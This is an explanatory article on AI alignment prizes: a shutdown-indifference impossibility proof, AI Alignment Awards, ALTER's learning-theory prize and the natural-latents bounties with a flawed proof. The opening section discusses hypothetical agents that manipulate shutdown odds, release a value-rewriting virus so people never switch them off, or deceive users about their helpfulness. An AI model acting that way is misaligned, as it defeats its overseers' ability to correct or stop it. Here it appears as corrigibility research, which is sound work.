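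Another option is to drop the pure bets condition. An agent that ignored the real probabilities and weighted the two cases equally would score the actions at 6, 5, 13.5 and 12.5. Its preferences are consistent, and it never sacrifices anything to influence P. But it chooses C over B, even though P is equally unlikely under both and B is the better bet. A commenter on Snyder's post sketched a similar design, with fixed weights for shutdown and no shutdown that depend on how worried the designers are at the start.

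Snyder's own example is a war between Northland and Southland. An agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges a little extra to carry a bet against the country he visits, and he will probably persuade its king to surrender. The numbers are different, but the four actions produce the same circle. Snyder also argued that one can construct a problem like this for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes. The agent may never face such a problem, but no design can satisfy both conditions in every situation.

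Snyder derived weak indifference from a more natural requirement. If two actions have the same expected utility when P happens, and the same when it doesn't, they can differ only in how likely they make P, so the agent should be indifferent between them. Suppose that action X is better than action Y in both cases, and that action Z has the payoffs of X but the same probability of P as Y. The agent prefers Z to Y by the pure bets condition and is indifferent between Z and X by the natural requirement, so it must prefer X to Y, as weak indifference requires. The argument assumes that the agent has preferences about actions like Z, which may not be available in practice, and one commenter asked how to construct them.

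The result exposes another fault in the approach that Soares and colleagues had studied, in which the agent's utility for shutting down always equals the utility it expects if left running. Suppose this agent wants paperclips, and somebody offers it a bet that has no effect on whether the shutdown button is pressed. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent accepts even if a press is almost certain, because the bet raises the utility it expects from running, its utility for shutting down rises to match, and the million lost paperclips are never counted.

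Soares expected the proof to be useful, because anyone who proposes a solution can now be asked which of the two conditions it breaks and why. He added that impossibility results have often revealed ways forward.

Commenters disagreed about whether each of the two conditions is desirable. One imagined an AI system whose task is to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that works sooner and also rewrites their values so that they never want to shut the system down. If neither plan carries any real risk of shutdown, the pure bets condition favours the virus. Another commenter thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down whenever its users want it to, rather than be indifferent to shutdown. Someone replied that such an agent would have a reason to influence what its users want, possibly by deceiving them about how helpful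 it is.

None of this affects the proof. If anything, the virus example is a reason to give up the pure bets condition. Snyder had recommended looking for agents that break one or both conditions in clear, limited ways that don't make them unsafe.

### Whether the prizes reached newcomers

AI Alignment Awards did not list its winners' affiliations or report how many of the 118 entries came from people new to the field, so there is no figure for how much of the money went to outsiders.

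The entry from Perez's team clearly doesn't fit the stated audience. Two other winners now work on alignment. According to a LessWrong profile, Ruthenis researches agent foundations, the basic theory of agents, and published a research agenda in 2025. Thornley is a postdoctoral associate at MIT whose main focus so far has been the shutdown problem. These profiles don't show whether the contest found two new researchers or paid two people who were already committed to the field. De Font-Reaulx's entry reads more like the work of an outsider. It drew on theories of how people understand each other's minds, called for more investment in cognitive neuroscience, and acknowledged that it needed to engage more with existing alignment research.

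Comments under the results give a little evidence of how people other than the winners saw the contest. One commenter wrote that it had been worth it because it "forced me to read more" about how complex the alignment problem is. Another had only just heard of the competition and asked when the next one would be.

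## The $50,000 ALTER prize that drew one submission

While AI Alignment Awards was collecting short essays, ALTER was offering a $50,000 prize for new mathematics on the learning-theoretic agenda, the research programme that Vanessa Kosoy had described in her winning essay for the AI Alignment Prize. Kosoy sat on ALTER's board and organised the ALTER prize.

### Theorems about what a learning agent can guarantee

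*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes the goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use such a theory to model an AI system and prove that it is aligned within the model, though someone would still have to check that the model fits the real system.

Many of the theorems she wants concern regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent could expect if it knew from the start how its environment worked and the reward it expects while still learning. Suppose one slot machine pays out $1 on 60 percent of plays and another pays out $1 on 40 percent, and a player doesn't know which is which. Over 10,000 plays, someone who knew would expect to win $6,000. A player who picks a machine at random every time expects $5,000, so that player's regret is $1,000 and grows by 10 cents with every play.

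A regret bound is a proven limit on an agent's regret that holds in every environment the agent might be in. If the limit grows with the square root of the number of plays, 100 times as many plays allow only 10 times as much regret, so the average regret per play shrinks towards zero.

No useful bound is possible when a single mistake is permanent. In one of Kosoy's examples, there are two possible environments. Action A leads permanently to a good state in one and a bad state in the other, and action B does the opposite. Suppose the good state gives one point per step and the bad state gives none. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can do no better than toss a coin, so it expects to lose half the points it could have earned, however long it runs. Learning theorists call irreversible steps like these traps, and many of their results assume there are none. Kosoy points out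 that this assumption is obviously false in the real world, where people can jump off cliffs.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Many results also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. A Bayesian agent starts with a range of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, and shifts its belief towards those that predict well. But the agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), this means that none of its hypotheses can fully describe the agent or a world that contains it. Agents that model each other have a similar problem. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends.

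Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a stream of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before. The first bit of each pair may follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to model. The agent can still use as its hypothesis the set of all distributions in which the second bit repeats the first, without deciding how likely each distribution is.

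The agent chooses the option with the best worst case over the set. Suppose it can bet on each bit, winning a point if right and losing one if wrong, or it can pass. It passes on the first bit because, whichever value it guesses, some distribution in the set makes that guess wrong. It then bets that the second bit will match the first, which wins under every distribution in the set and guarantees it one point per pair.

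Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define regret to match by comparing the learner with someone who knows which set is correct but not what will happen within it. In the betting game, that person is sure of one point per pair. If the learner is initially unsure whether the second bit repeats or reverses the first, it can pass on the first pair, see which rule holds and bet correctly from then on, for a total regret of one point. It never learns to predict the first bit of each pair, but this doesn't add to its regret. The full theory is a little more general. It attaches a numerical offset to each distribution, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains.

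### What an entry had to contain

Kosoy (2022), in *[Closed] Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*, announced the prize in September 2022 and set a deadline of 1 October 2023. Entrants could choose from eight topics:

1. The mathematical properties of a definition of intelligence that uses algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.
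2. Models of how an AI system could learn people's values, building on that definition.
3. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's hypotheses are about the universe as a whole and not just its own actions and observations.
4. Infra-Bayesian logic, a combination of logic and probability theory.
5. The behaviour of learning agents in populations of other agents, and whether infra-Bayesianism helps them to learn about each other.
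6. Conjectures connecting a type of equilibrium in game theory with superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners should cooperate because they will all make the same choice.
7. Infra-Bayesian agents that can run programs and learn from the output.
8. Learning in environments that contain traps.

An entry had to make a substantial contribution to the mathematics of one topic. It needed either a new theorem that was hard to prove or a new and unexpected definition with a range of natural properties. Kosoy listed several known results that would have been good enough when they were new, including the main theorem of her 2017 paper.

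That theorem concerns a list of incomplete models, which are sets of distributions like the one for the repeating bits. The list may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. Kosoy proved that, under some technical conditions, a single forecasting method works for the whole list. With probability 1, its forecasts converge to every model on the list that fits the process generating the data. This holds even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing whatever the models leave open.

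The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. For each model, Kosoy introduces gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts disagree with it. She uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some prices always leave the gamblers as a group with no net profit, and then shows that no single gambler can make unlimited profit. Suppose the forecaster kept giving only a 70 percent chance that the second bit of each pair would match the first. A gambler could pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bits match, and make 30 cents on every pair forever. Since no gambler can do this, the forecast has to approach 100 percent.

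The theorem gives no rate of convergence, though *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) has since bounded the total error for a narrower class of models. It also doesn't account for the computation required, and it covers prediction but not action. So an entry didn't need to be immediately useful for alignment, but it did need mathematics of roughly this difficulty. Kosoy's own prize-winning 2018 essay would probably not have qualified.

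Kosoy was to pick three finalists, and she, Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan would then score them. An entry needed 12 points to win, an average of 3 out of 4 from each judge. It could win despite a zero from one judge if the other three gave it full marks, but two scores of 1 would have ruled it out. Kosoy didn't define the scores, so her examples were the best available guide to the standard.

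### A prize meant as a hiring test

Kosoy wrote that hiring researchers to continue the agenda was her "foremost reason" for organising the prize. ALTER would consider hiring winners who wanted a job there, but did not guarantee them one. She disagreed with Nate Soares, who had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much. She thought her agenda had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel.

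ALTER had already tried a job advertisement. *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* offered $60,000 to $180,000 a year to someone who had proved original theorems and could get results "with minimal or no guidance". It included six of the prize's eight topics. In the prize announcement, Kosoy promised no mentoring and said one advantage of a prize was that it could find people who didn't need any. She did expect to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel answered technical questions on Discord.

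An ALTER employee could learn the theory on a salary, while an entrant had to learn it unpaid and then prove something new. If this took six months, an employee at the bottom of ALTER's pay range would have earned $30,000 in that time, so an entrant needed a 60 percent chance of winning the $50,000 to break even. An employee at the top of the range would have earned $90,000, more than the prize. The chance of a job made the prize more attractive, but an entrant couldn't count on getting one either.

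### Why only one person or team entered

A commenter on the prize announcement reported that the contest received one submission, which was not good enough to win. Kosoy had said in advance that scores would stay private, and she does not appear to have published what the entry was about.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the single submission, since entrants had more than a year and one reader praised the announcement for coming so early. Another reader was sorry to be "far from good enough" to contribute.

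Learning the theory would have taken a large part of that year. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* lists 15 textbooks on general mathematics and AI theory, though often only certain chapters, before reinforcement learning theory and the agenda itself. A trained mathematician would know some of this already, but infra-Bayesianism was new to almost everyone. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to help explain it. Kosoy acknowledged that most writing on the agenda was technical and left people confused about its purpose. She wrote her 2023 overview partly for people entering the prize, but it came out in April, less than six months before the deadline.

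Few people had the right skills, and some of them could not enter. The rules barred judges, board members and anyone ALTER employed or supported, including Kosoy, Appel and Vadim Weinstein, a mathematician ALTER had hired to work with Kosoy. Kosoy posted the announcement on the Alignment Forum and related sites, where a specialist in learning theory might never see it. When a reader suggested posting the earlier job advertisement on a website for academic mathematicians, she replied that she planned to advertise more widely in the future but not yet.

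The effect of the high standard is harder to judge. Anyone who had already finished a relevant theorem could have emailed it in at no risk, even if they were also submitting it to a journal. The near absence of entries therefore suggests that few people finished anything, rather than that many finished work and decided it was too weak. If the standard put people off, it probably did so before they started. The prize also offered no smaller award for a useful partial result, whereas AI Alignment Awards paid for proposals that its judges only partly believed in.

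Later evidence suggests that more mentoring would not have been enough, though it might have helped. Soon after the deadline, ALTER received well over 100 responses to a call for people interested in mathematical alignment, though responding took far less effort than proving a theorem. Then Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, proposed a three-month programme with a stipend, weekly calls and two to four places. The projects were much easier than the prize and typically involved giving a clearer or more rigorous account of an existing idea, but applicants still needed research experience in mathematics. Kosoy called the initial interest "modest" and asked what was holding people back. One person said they were waiting until after a course on learning theory.

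The most likely main reason for the single submission is therefore that few people were able to compete, and the months of unpaid study gave those few a reason to do something else.

### Other ways of finding researchers

ALTER and Kosoy went back to hiring people directly. This became harder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because FTX's charitable fund had paid for Weinstein's job. ALTER had to look for other funding, and its bank stopped it from receiving money from international organisations. By early 2024, a separate American project that ALTER supported had hired Gergely Szucs, who has a Stanford doctorate in mathematics. According to David Manheim (2024), in *ALTER Israel*, the project then hired Appel, one of the prize's judges. ALTER also secured $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment, more than six times the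 value of the prize.

Kosoy also became a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones. Its scholars produced work on bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents and on the running time of string machines, a way of building automata out of diagrams. These projects were smaller than what the prize called for, and the scholars had help.

Szucs and Kōshin, a colleague at the Monastic Academy, took on the earlier problem of teaching the background. Szucs had written a set of problems for a workshop in 2024, and afterwards they decided to design a course that would teach people enough to solve them. They realised the course would be long, so they started with a six-week trial in March and April 2025. It took four hours a week and was for people with the mathematical ability of a university maths major. Applicants had to submit solutions to two entry problems.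 The trial cost $200, but participants got back $25 for each week they attended and the remaining $50 for finishing.

The 2025 mentorship programme never ran because it lacked funding, and Kosoy pointed applicants to an existing fellowship instead. She and Appel now work as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's request for funding to hire a third researcher, lists failing to find a suitable person first among the likely causes of failure. The request raised nothing, although the group had spent about $400,000 from other funders in the previous year.

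Vinayak Pathak, who had shown interest in the mentorship programme, did end up working on the agenda. He had asked to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply, and Kosoy added some examples to her post. By October 2026, Pathak was at CORAL and had written the paper on robust bandits with her. The paper studies how much computation a learner needs in one infra-Bayesian setting, a problem Kosoy had listed as open in her overview for prize entrants.

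## The natural latents conjecture and its $500 bounty

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty on a conjecture that anyone who has taken a first course in information theory can follow, whereas the ALTER prize had required months of study. The conjecture came from a broader question about when one agent can express another agent's concepts in its own terms.

### Translating between two models of the world

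Two people can make identical predictions and explain them in completely different ways, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. This matters for alignment because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out, people's goals concern things in their own models of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than the position of every particle. An AI system might predict the world perfectly well without any internal variable that corresponds to the friend's happiness.

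Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X and Y, and agree on how likely every combination is. Each agent has a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains what they observe. Wentworth and Lorell require each latent to explain the whole connection between X and Y, so that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about Y from X. They call this mediation. For example, X and Y might be the states of two distant parts of a gas in a container. Measuring one part helps you predict the other, unless you already know the temperature.

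Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. She gets it if her latent also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, meaning you can work out its value from X alone and also from Y alone. Temperature roughly qualifies, since you can measure it in either part of the gas.

The proof is short. Once Bob knows his own latent, X and Y are independent for him. Alice's latent is a function of X and also a function of Y, and the two functions always give the same answer. If two independent quantities always agree, neither can vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

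Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X learns nothing about Y from hearing X again. Alice's latent must then be a function of X, and by the same argument it must be a function of Y. Only a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy, called a natural latent, comes with the guarantee.

The result makes strong assumptions about the two agents, who have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X and Y. Many pairs of observables also have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

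### Entropy, mutual information and the two definitions

In practice these conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy of X, H(X), is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss that comes up heads 89 percent of the time has about half a bit, because you can usually guess the result. H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once you know Y.

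The mutual information of X and Y, I(X;Y), is H(X) − H(X|Y), the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces your uncertainty about X. Knowing X reduces your uncertainty about Y by the same amount. I(X;Y|L) is the mutual information that remains once you know L, and it is zero if L explains the whole connection between X and Y.

A latent L is a stochastic natural latent with error at most ε if:

- I(X;Y|L) ≤ ε, so L explains almost all of the connection between X and Y.
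- I(L;Y|X) ≤ ε, so someone who knows X learns almost nothing more about L from Y.
- I(L;X|Y) ≤ ε, so someone who knows Y learns almost nothing more about L from X.

For a deterministic natural latent, the first condition is the same, but the other two become H(L|X) ≤ ε and H(L|Y) ≤ ε, so either observable alone must determine L almost completely. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because learning Y can't remove more uncertainty about L than remains once X is known.

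A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrated the difference between the two kinds of latent with a mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Suppose both happen over about the same range of temperatures. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, checking your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because you still don't know the exact temperature. Whether the temperature is inside that range is a deterministic natural latent.

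A stochastic natural latent can also contain pure noise. If L satisfies the conditions, so does L combined with the result of a fair coin toss, because the toss is independent of X and Y. But adding the toss to L raises both H(L|X) and H(L|Y) by one bit, so not every stochastic natural latent is deterministic. Wentworth and Lorell instead conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, some deterministic natural latent, possibly a different variable, exists for the same X and Y with an error of roughly ε.

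They said that a bound of 2ε or 3ε would be fine, and wanted it to hold for large errors as well as small ones. The bound matters because some deterministic latent always exists if you allow enough error. A constant, for instance, satisfies both redundancy conditions perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X;Y).

### The proof when the errors are zero

Suppose someone chooses a suit at random, then draws a card of that suit from each of two decks. X is the first card and Y is the second. If we mark a dot for every card in each deck and connect any two cards that can come up together, the dots form four separate blocks, one for each suit.

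For any stochastic natural latent L with no error, if cards x and y can come up together, the probability of each value of L is the same given x, given y or given both. Lines connect all the cards in a block, so these probabilities are the same throughout the block. Within a block, L is therefore noise, independent of the cards.

By assumption, X and Y are independent once you know L. They stay independent if you also learn the block, since either card alone identifies it. L is noise within the block, so X and Y are still independent if you know only the block. The block's label therefore explains the whole connection between X and Y, and because you can read it off either card, it is a deterministic natural latent with no error. The argument works for any X and Y with finitely many values.

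The blocks are very fragile, though. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a fair bit and a copy of it that has a 1 percent chance of being replaced with a fresh random bit. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but all four combinations are now possible, so the two blocks merge into one and the label carries no information.

### Why approximation makes the problem hard

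Wentworth and Lorell's usual example is a die or coin of unknown bias. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X is the results of 1,000 flips of the coin, and Y is the results of another 1,000.

The two batches, X and Y, are independent given the bias, L. Seeing either batch after the other doubles the data, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so the bias is a stochastic natural latent with errors of about 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits. But the bias has infinitely many decimal places, and a thousand flips determine only the first one or two, so H(L|X) is infinite.

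The obvious remedy is to round the bias to fewer digits. The table shows approximate errors in bits for three levels of rounding.

| Latent | Information the batches still share once you know the latent | Uncertainty about the latent once you know one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the range the bias is in | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Which tenth | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Which hundredth | Under 0.1 | 2.3 |

With heavy rounding, either batch alone is enough to work out the latent. But if the first batch has 100 heads, the second will probably have about 100 too, and knowing only that the bias is below one half doesn't account for that. With light rounding, the latent accounts for almost everything the batches share, but neither batch alone is enough to work it out.

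Rounding the bias to tenths is a good compromise here. If the uncertainty is counted once for each batch, the errors add up to about 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for the exact bias as a stochastic latent. Proving the conjecture this way would require showing that a good compromise exists for every possible X and Y, including those whose latents cannot be rounded.

In the comments on the bounty, Wentworth called rounding a good approach and one of the main ones he would try. Another commenter then used yes-or-no variables to construct examples in which the stochastic latent already had only two values. A reader pointed out that if the conjecture held for these examples, it had to be for some reason other than rounding.

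### A worked example with two bits

The difficulty remains even when X and Y are single bits. Let X be a fair bit and let Y be X flipped with probability 0.11. Both I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) are then about half a bit, so Y carries about half of the information in X. The table gives the errors of four latents, using the deterministic conditions for the first three and the stochastic ones for the last.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, knowing X | Redundancy error, knowing Y | Total |
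|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| A partly random latent | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

Harwood and Gillen found the form of the last latent by numerical search. If the two bits differ, the latent is the result of a fair coin toss. If they agree, it takes their shared value about 95 percent of the time in this case. The randomness lets it mix features of a constant and a copy, which no deterministic latent can do.

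The best deterministic total is about 1.82 times the best stochastic total. This is the highest ratio for fair bits, because a constant does better when more noise leaves X and Y sharing less, and a copy does better when there is less noise. Harwood and Gillen found no higher ratio when they varied the chances of 0 and 1, or when they gave X and Y three possible values each. The highest reliable ratios with three values were around 1.79. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but warned that their optimiser often got stuck on larger problems.

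Wentworth and Lorell's ε limits each error separately, so a ratio of 1.82 between totals does not show that their hoped-for 2ε is achievable. In the example, the copy's largest error is almost five times the random latent's. The latent that is 1 only when both bits are 1 has half the copy's largest error, although its total is slightly higher. Commenters on the bounty reported other examples in which every deterministic latent they tried had a largest error more than five times the stochastic latent's, but they hadn't shown that no better deterministic latent existed. Multiples of 2 or 3 may therefore have been optimistic.

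Harwood and Gillen hoped to prove the conjecture using only simple latents, namely a constant, a copy of X or a copy of Y. This would work if the best of these never had an error far above that of the best stochastic latent. A commenter found a counterexample. Let X and Y be strings of 2*k* random bits that have the same first half and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a perfect deterministic natural latent, but the constant and the two copies each have an error of *k* bits. A general proof therefore has to construct a latent like the shared half, or at least show that one exists.

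### The second bounty

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a stronger conjecture about "redunds", their name for variables that satisfy the two stochastic redundancy conditions but don't have to explain the connection between X and Y. In the card example, the suit and its colour are both redunds.

They wanted a proof that a maximal redund always exists. A maximal redund contains almost all the information X and Y give about any other redund, and X and Y together almost determine its value. As before, its errors had to be a small multiple of the error allowed for ordinary redunds. A good enough proof would also settle the first conjecture, because a stochastic natural latent is itself a redund. A maximal redund would therefore contain almost all of the latent's information about X and Y, including the information that explains how X and Y are connected.

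The proof for the zero-error case uses the same blocks. Any redund has the same probability distribution throughout a block, so once you know the block, X and Y give no further information about the redund. The block's label is therefore a maximal redund. This proof is shorter than the first because it doesn't have to show that X and Y are independent within each block. The label was already familiar in information theory. As *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains, Gács and Körner used its entropy in 1973 to measure what two observers can both extract with certainty.

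A commenter soon noticed a problem with the approximate version, which is that shared and unshared information can be impossible to separate. Suppose X is a string of 1,000 random bits and Y is a copy in which each bit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Any single bit of X is a redund with an error of about 0.08 bits, so a maximal redund has to hold most of the information about all 1,000 bits. A copy of all of X would do this, but with an error of about 81 bits, and the error grows with the length of the string.

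The commenter did not prove that a better-chosen variable couldn't avoid this growth, but the missing step can be filled in. The 1,000 pairs of bits are independent, so the chain rule for mutual information gives a lower bound on the total error with one term per pair. A noisy pair forms a single block, so its term can be zero only if the variable holds no information about that pair. A variable that must hold most of the information in every bit therefore incurs some fixed minimum error on each pair, and the total grows with the length of the string. Low enough noise and a long enough string will push the error past any proposed multiple.

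Another commenter later proposed a seemingly simpler counterexample, in which Y is a perfect copy of an *n*-bit string X, except that the whole copy is erased with a small probability ε. The commenter argued that the error of a maximal redund would have to be around *n* times ε. But the error doesn't have to grow with *n*, because Y itself holds almost all the information in every redund. Y's only redundancy error is the uncertainty about whether the erasure happened, which is at most 1 bit for any *n*.

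The first counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture with a fixed multiple, which is the version the bounty asked about. Wentworth and Lorell do not appear to have announced a verdict or closed the bounty, so it seems to be formally open. A weaker conjecture might still be true. The first commenter suggested allowing a redund more error if it holds more shared information, or considering only variables with a sparse, hierarchical structure.

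### What the sponsors wanted to do with a proof

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the first conjecture largely to improve a paper. In the version they finished in March 2025, they used stochastic natural latents and asked when Alice's latent could be "faithfully expressed" in Bob's terms. In the exact case, as *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains, this means you can compute Alice's latent from Bob's plus some noise independent of everything else.

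The noise complicated the paper. Alice and Bob have separate models, so Wentworth and Lorell needed a section on which model should contain both latents. Almost every theorem also had to assume that the two latents were connected only through the environment. With deterministic latents, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, and both complications disappear.

In the post that introduced the later version, *Natural Latents*, they called the earlier paper "mediocre" and said that an ugly, confusing caveat applied to all of it. They had known at the time that deterministic latents would be neater, but worried that the deterministic conditions were too narrow to apply to real cases. A proof of the conjecture would remove that worry.

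They rewrote the paper to use deterministic latents in September 2025, two weeks after announcing the proof that later turned out to be flawed. The flaw doesn't affect the new theorems, which start from the deterministic conditions and don't rely on the conjecture. But it left open whether they cover as many cases as the old ones.

The conjecture also had a possible use in analysing data. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for, because you can search a dataset for three variables such that each explains the connection between the other two. If the conjecture is true, any three such variables also have a deterministic natural latent, which researchers could then try to compute, though a proof that it exists wouldn't necessarily show them how.

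## How the natural latents bounty led to a false proof and then a machine-checked one

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell closed the first natural latents bounty with a proof of their own. They joked on the bounty page that they would accept the $500 themselves. They had spent most of four months on the conjecture, which was holding up their other work. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claims that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error at most 9ε.

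### The two steps of the 2025 proof

The first step, resampling, replaces the latent L with a new one, L′. You ignore the actual value of L and draw L′ at random from the distribution of L given Y. Since L′ depends only on Y, you learn nothing more about it from X once you know Y, so one of the two redundancy errors is exactly zero.

Wentworth and Lorell believed the other errors could rise to at most 9ε. They had published this lemma separately, as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It concerned redundancy, but it also seemed to cover mediation, because the three stochastic conditions are symmetric in X, Y and L. In each condition, a different one of the three variables explains the connection between the other two.

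The second step is to find a latent that is at least as good as L′ and is Pareto optimal, meaning that reducing any one of its errors would increase another. Wentworth and Lorell used calculus to show that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same value of Y, merging them (coarse-graining) makes none of the errors worse. Once all such values are merged, the latent is a function of Y, so knowing Y removes any uncertainty about the latent that remains given X. The stochastic error I(L;Y|X) therefore equals the deterministic error H(L|X), and the latent meets the deterministic conditions.

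In the example of the foggy mirror and the goose pimples, you would guess a temperature from the mirror, then merge temperatures until the only information left was whether the mirror fogs.

The second step depends on the first. When the sponsors optimised latents numerically without resampling them, the latents' values often couldn't be merged in this way.

### The flaw in the resampling step

Harwood and Gillen had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project with Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. The sponsors closed it just before the pair started, so they worked through the published proof instead and found the flaw after about 20 hours.

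Their program had found a case in which resampling multiplied the largest redundancy error by more than 10. Gillen was sure this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. They then repeated the calculation at much higher precision, and the result held. Lorell replied that the sponsors had seen similar cases and had also dismissed them as numerical error.

The mistake is in how the lemma handles small errors. Its proof uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. The sponsors also use it to define a latent's errors. Replacing the latent with a blank most of the time shrinks all these errors in proportion, so Wentworth and Lorell thought they only had to prove the lemma for tiny errors. When two distributions are nearly identical, the KL divergence between them is close to the square of a straight-line distance.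 Their proof then goes from the original distribution to the resampled one in three steps, each at most √ε long in suitable units. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

But blanking out the latent makes probabilities small without making them similar. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a thousand under one distribution and one in a billion under another. The true divergence is about 6.4 times the straight-line estimate, and that ratio stays the same if you make both probabilities a thousand times smaller.

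An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| X | Y | L | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | One in a trillion |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | One in a trillion |

L is a copy of X, so Y adds nothing about L once you know X. If you know only that Y is 1, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and learning X then gives you one bit about L. The probability that Y is 1 is 2 in a trillion, so this redundancy error is 2 trillionths of a bit. The mediation error is zero.

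To resample L from Y, you toss a coin whenever Y is 1. Occasionally X is 0, Y is 1 and the coin makes L′ equal to 1. Given only that X is 0, the chance that L′ is 1 is about one in two trillion. Learning Y raises it to one half, a gain of about 40 bits. This happens about once in two trillion trials, so it adds roughly 20 trillionths of a bit to the average. The largest error has grown about tenfold, which is more than the lemma allows. If the rare events had a probability of one in a trillion trillion, it would grow about twentyfold, and making them rarer still would increase it without limit.

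The lemma assumed that every combination of values is possible, but giving the missing combinations a far smaller probability would satisfy that assumption and hardly change the figures. Resampling from X would work here, because L already copies X. If you put two such systems side by side and swap X and Y in one of them, resampling from either X or Y fails.

This example refutes the lemma but not the conjecture. L is itself a good deterministic latent, since either observable nearly determines it.

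Lorell posted a family of counterexamples in which the error ratio grows in proportion to a parameter with no upper limit, so the lemma would still be false if 9 were replaced with a larger constant. At the time, Lorell thought there was a more than 80 percent chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of the sponsors' theory.

### Attempts to repair the proof

At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling lemma that used a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it never exceeds one bit, however surprising an event is, and the 40-bit surprise in the example is no longer a problem. Under this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. But the sponsors had used KL divergence in nearly all their earlier work, and Lorell wasn't sure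 that they should switch.

Lorell also proved a weaker result about KL divergence after some back and forth with a language model, and took this as a small sign that language models could be useful in the work. The weaker result measures the error by averaging over the original distribution instead of the resampled one. In the example, the original distribution never combines X = 0 with L = 1, so that surprising case doesn't count toward the error.

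Harwood and Gillen wanted to keep the original measure. They had searched for counterexamples to the conjecture itself and found none, so they expected somebody could still prove it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, paid for Harwood's part of the work.

In an interim update, Harwood proved that if a latent is any function of X and Y together, its two redundancy errors are at most H(Y|X) and H(X|Y). The update also reported that once the pair of bits became less closely related than a certain point, the best stochastic latent found was a constant, which is deterministic, so randomness no longer gave any advantage.

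By January 2026, Harwood and Gillen had nearly proved the conjecture for two fair bits, with the ratio of about 1.82 that their numerical searches had found. How often the bits differ fully describes such a pair. They fixed the features shared by the best latents in those searches, which left one free parameter, and found its best value exactly as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They also showed that any small change to the resulting latent increases its total error. They hadn't ruled out a very different latent with a smaller error, though they didn't expect ruling it out to be hard.

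Their attempts at a general proof failed. In the one that relied on simple latents, they assumed that all three stochastic errors were much smaller than those of a constant or a copy and looked for a contradiction, but didn't find one. The commenter's example of two strings with a shared half shows that this assumption doesn't lead to a contradiction in general.

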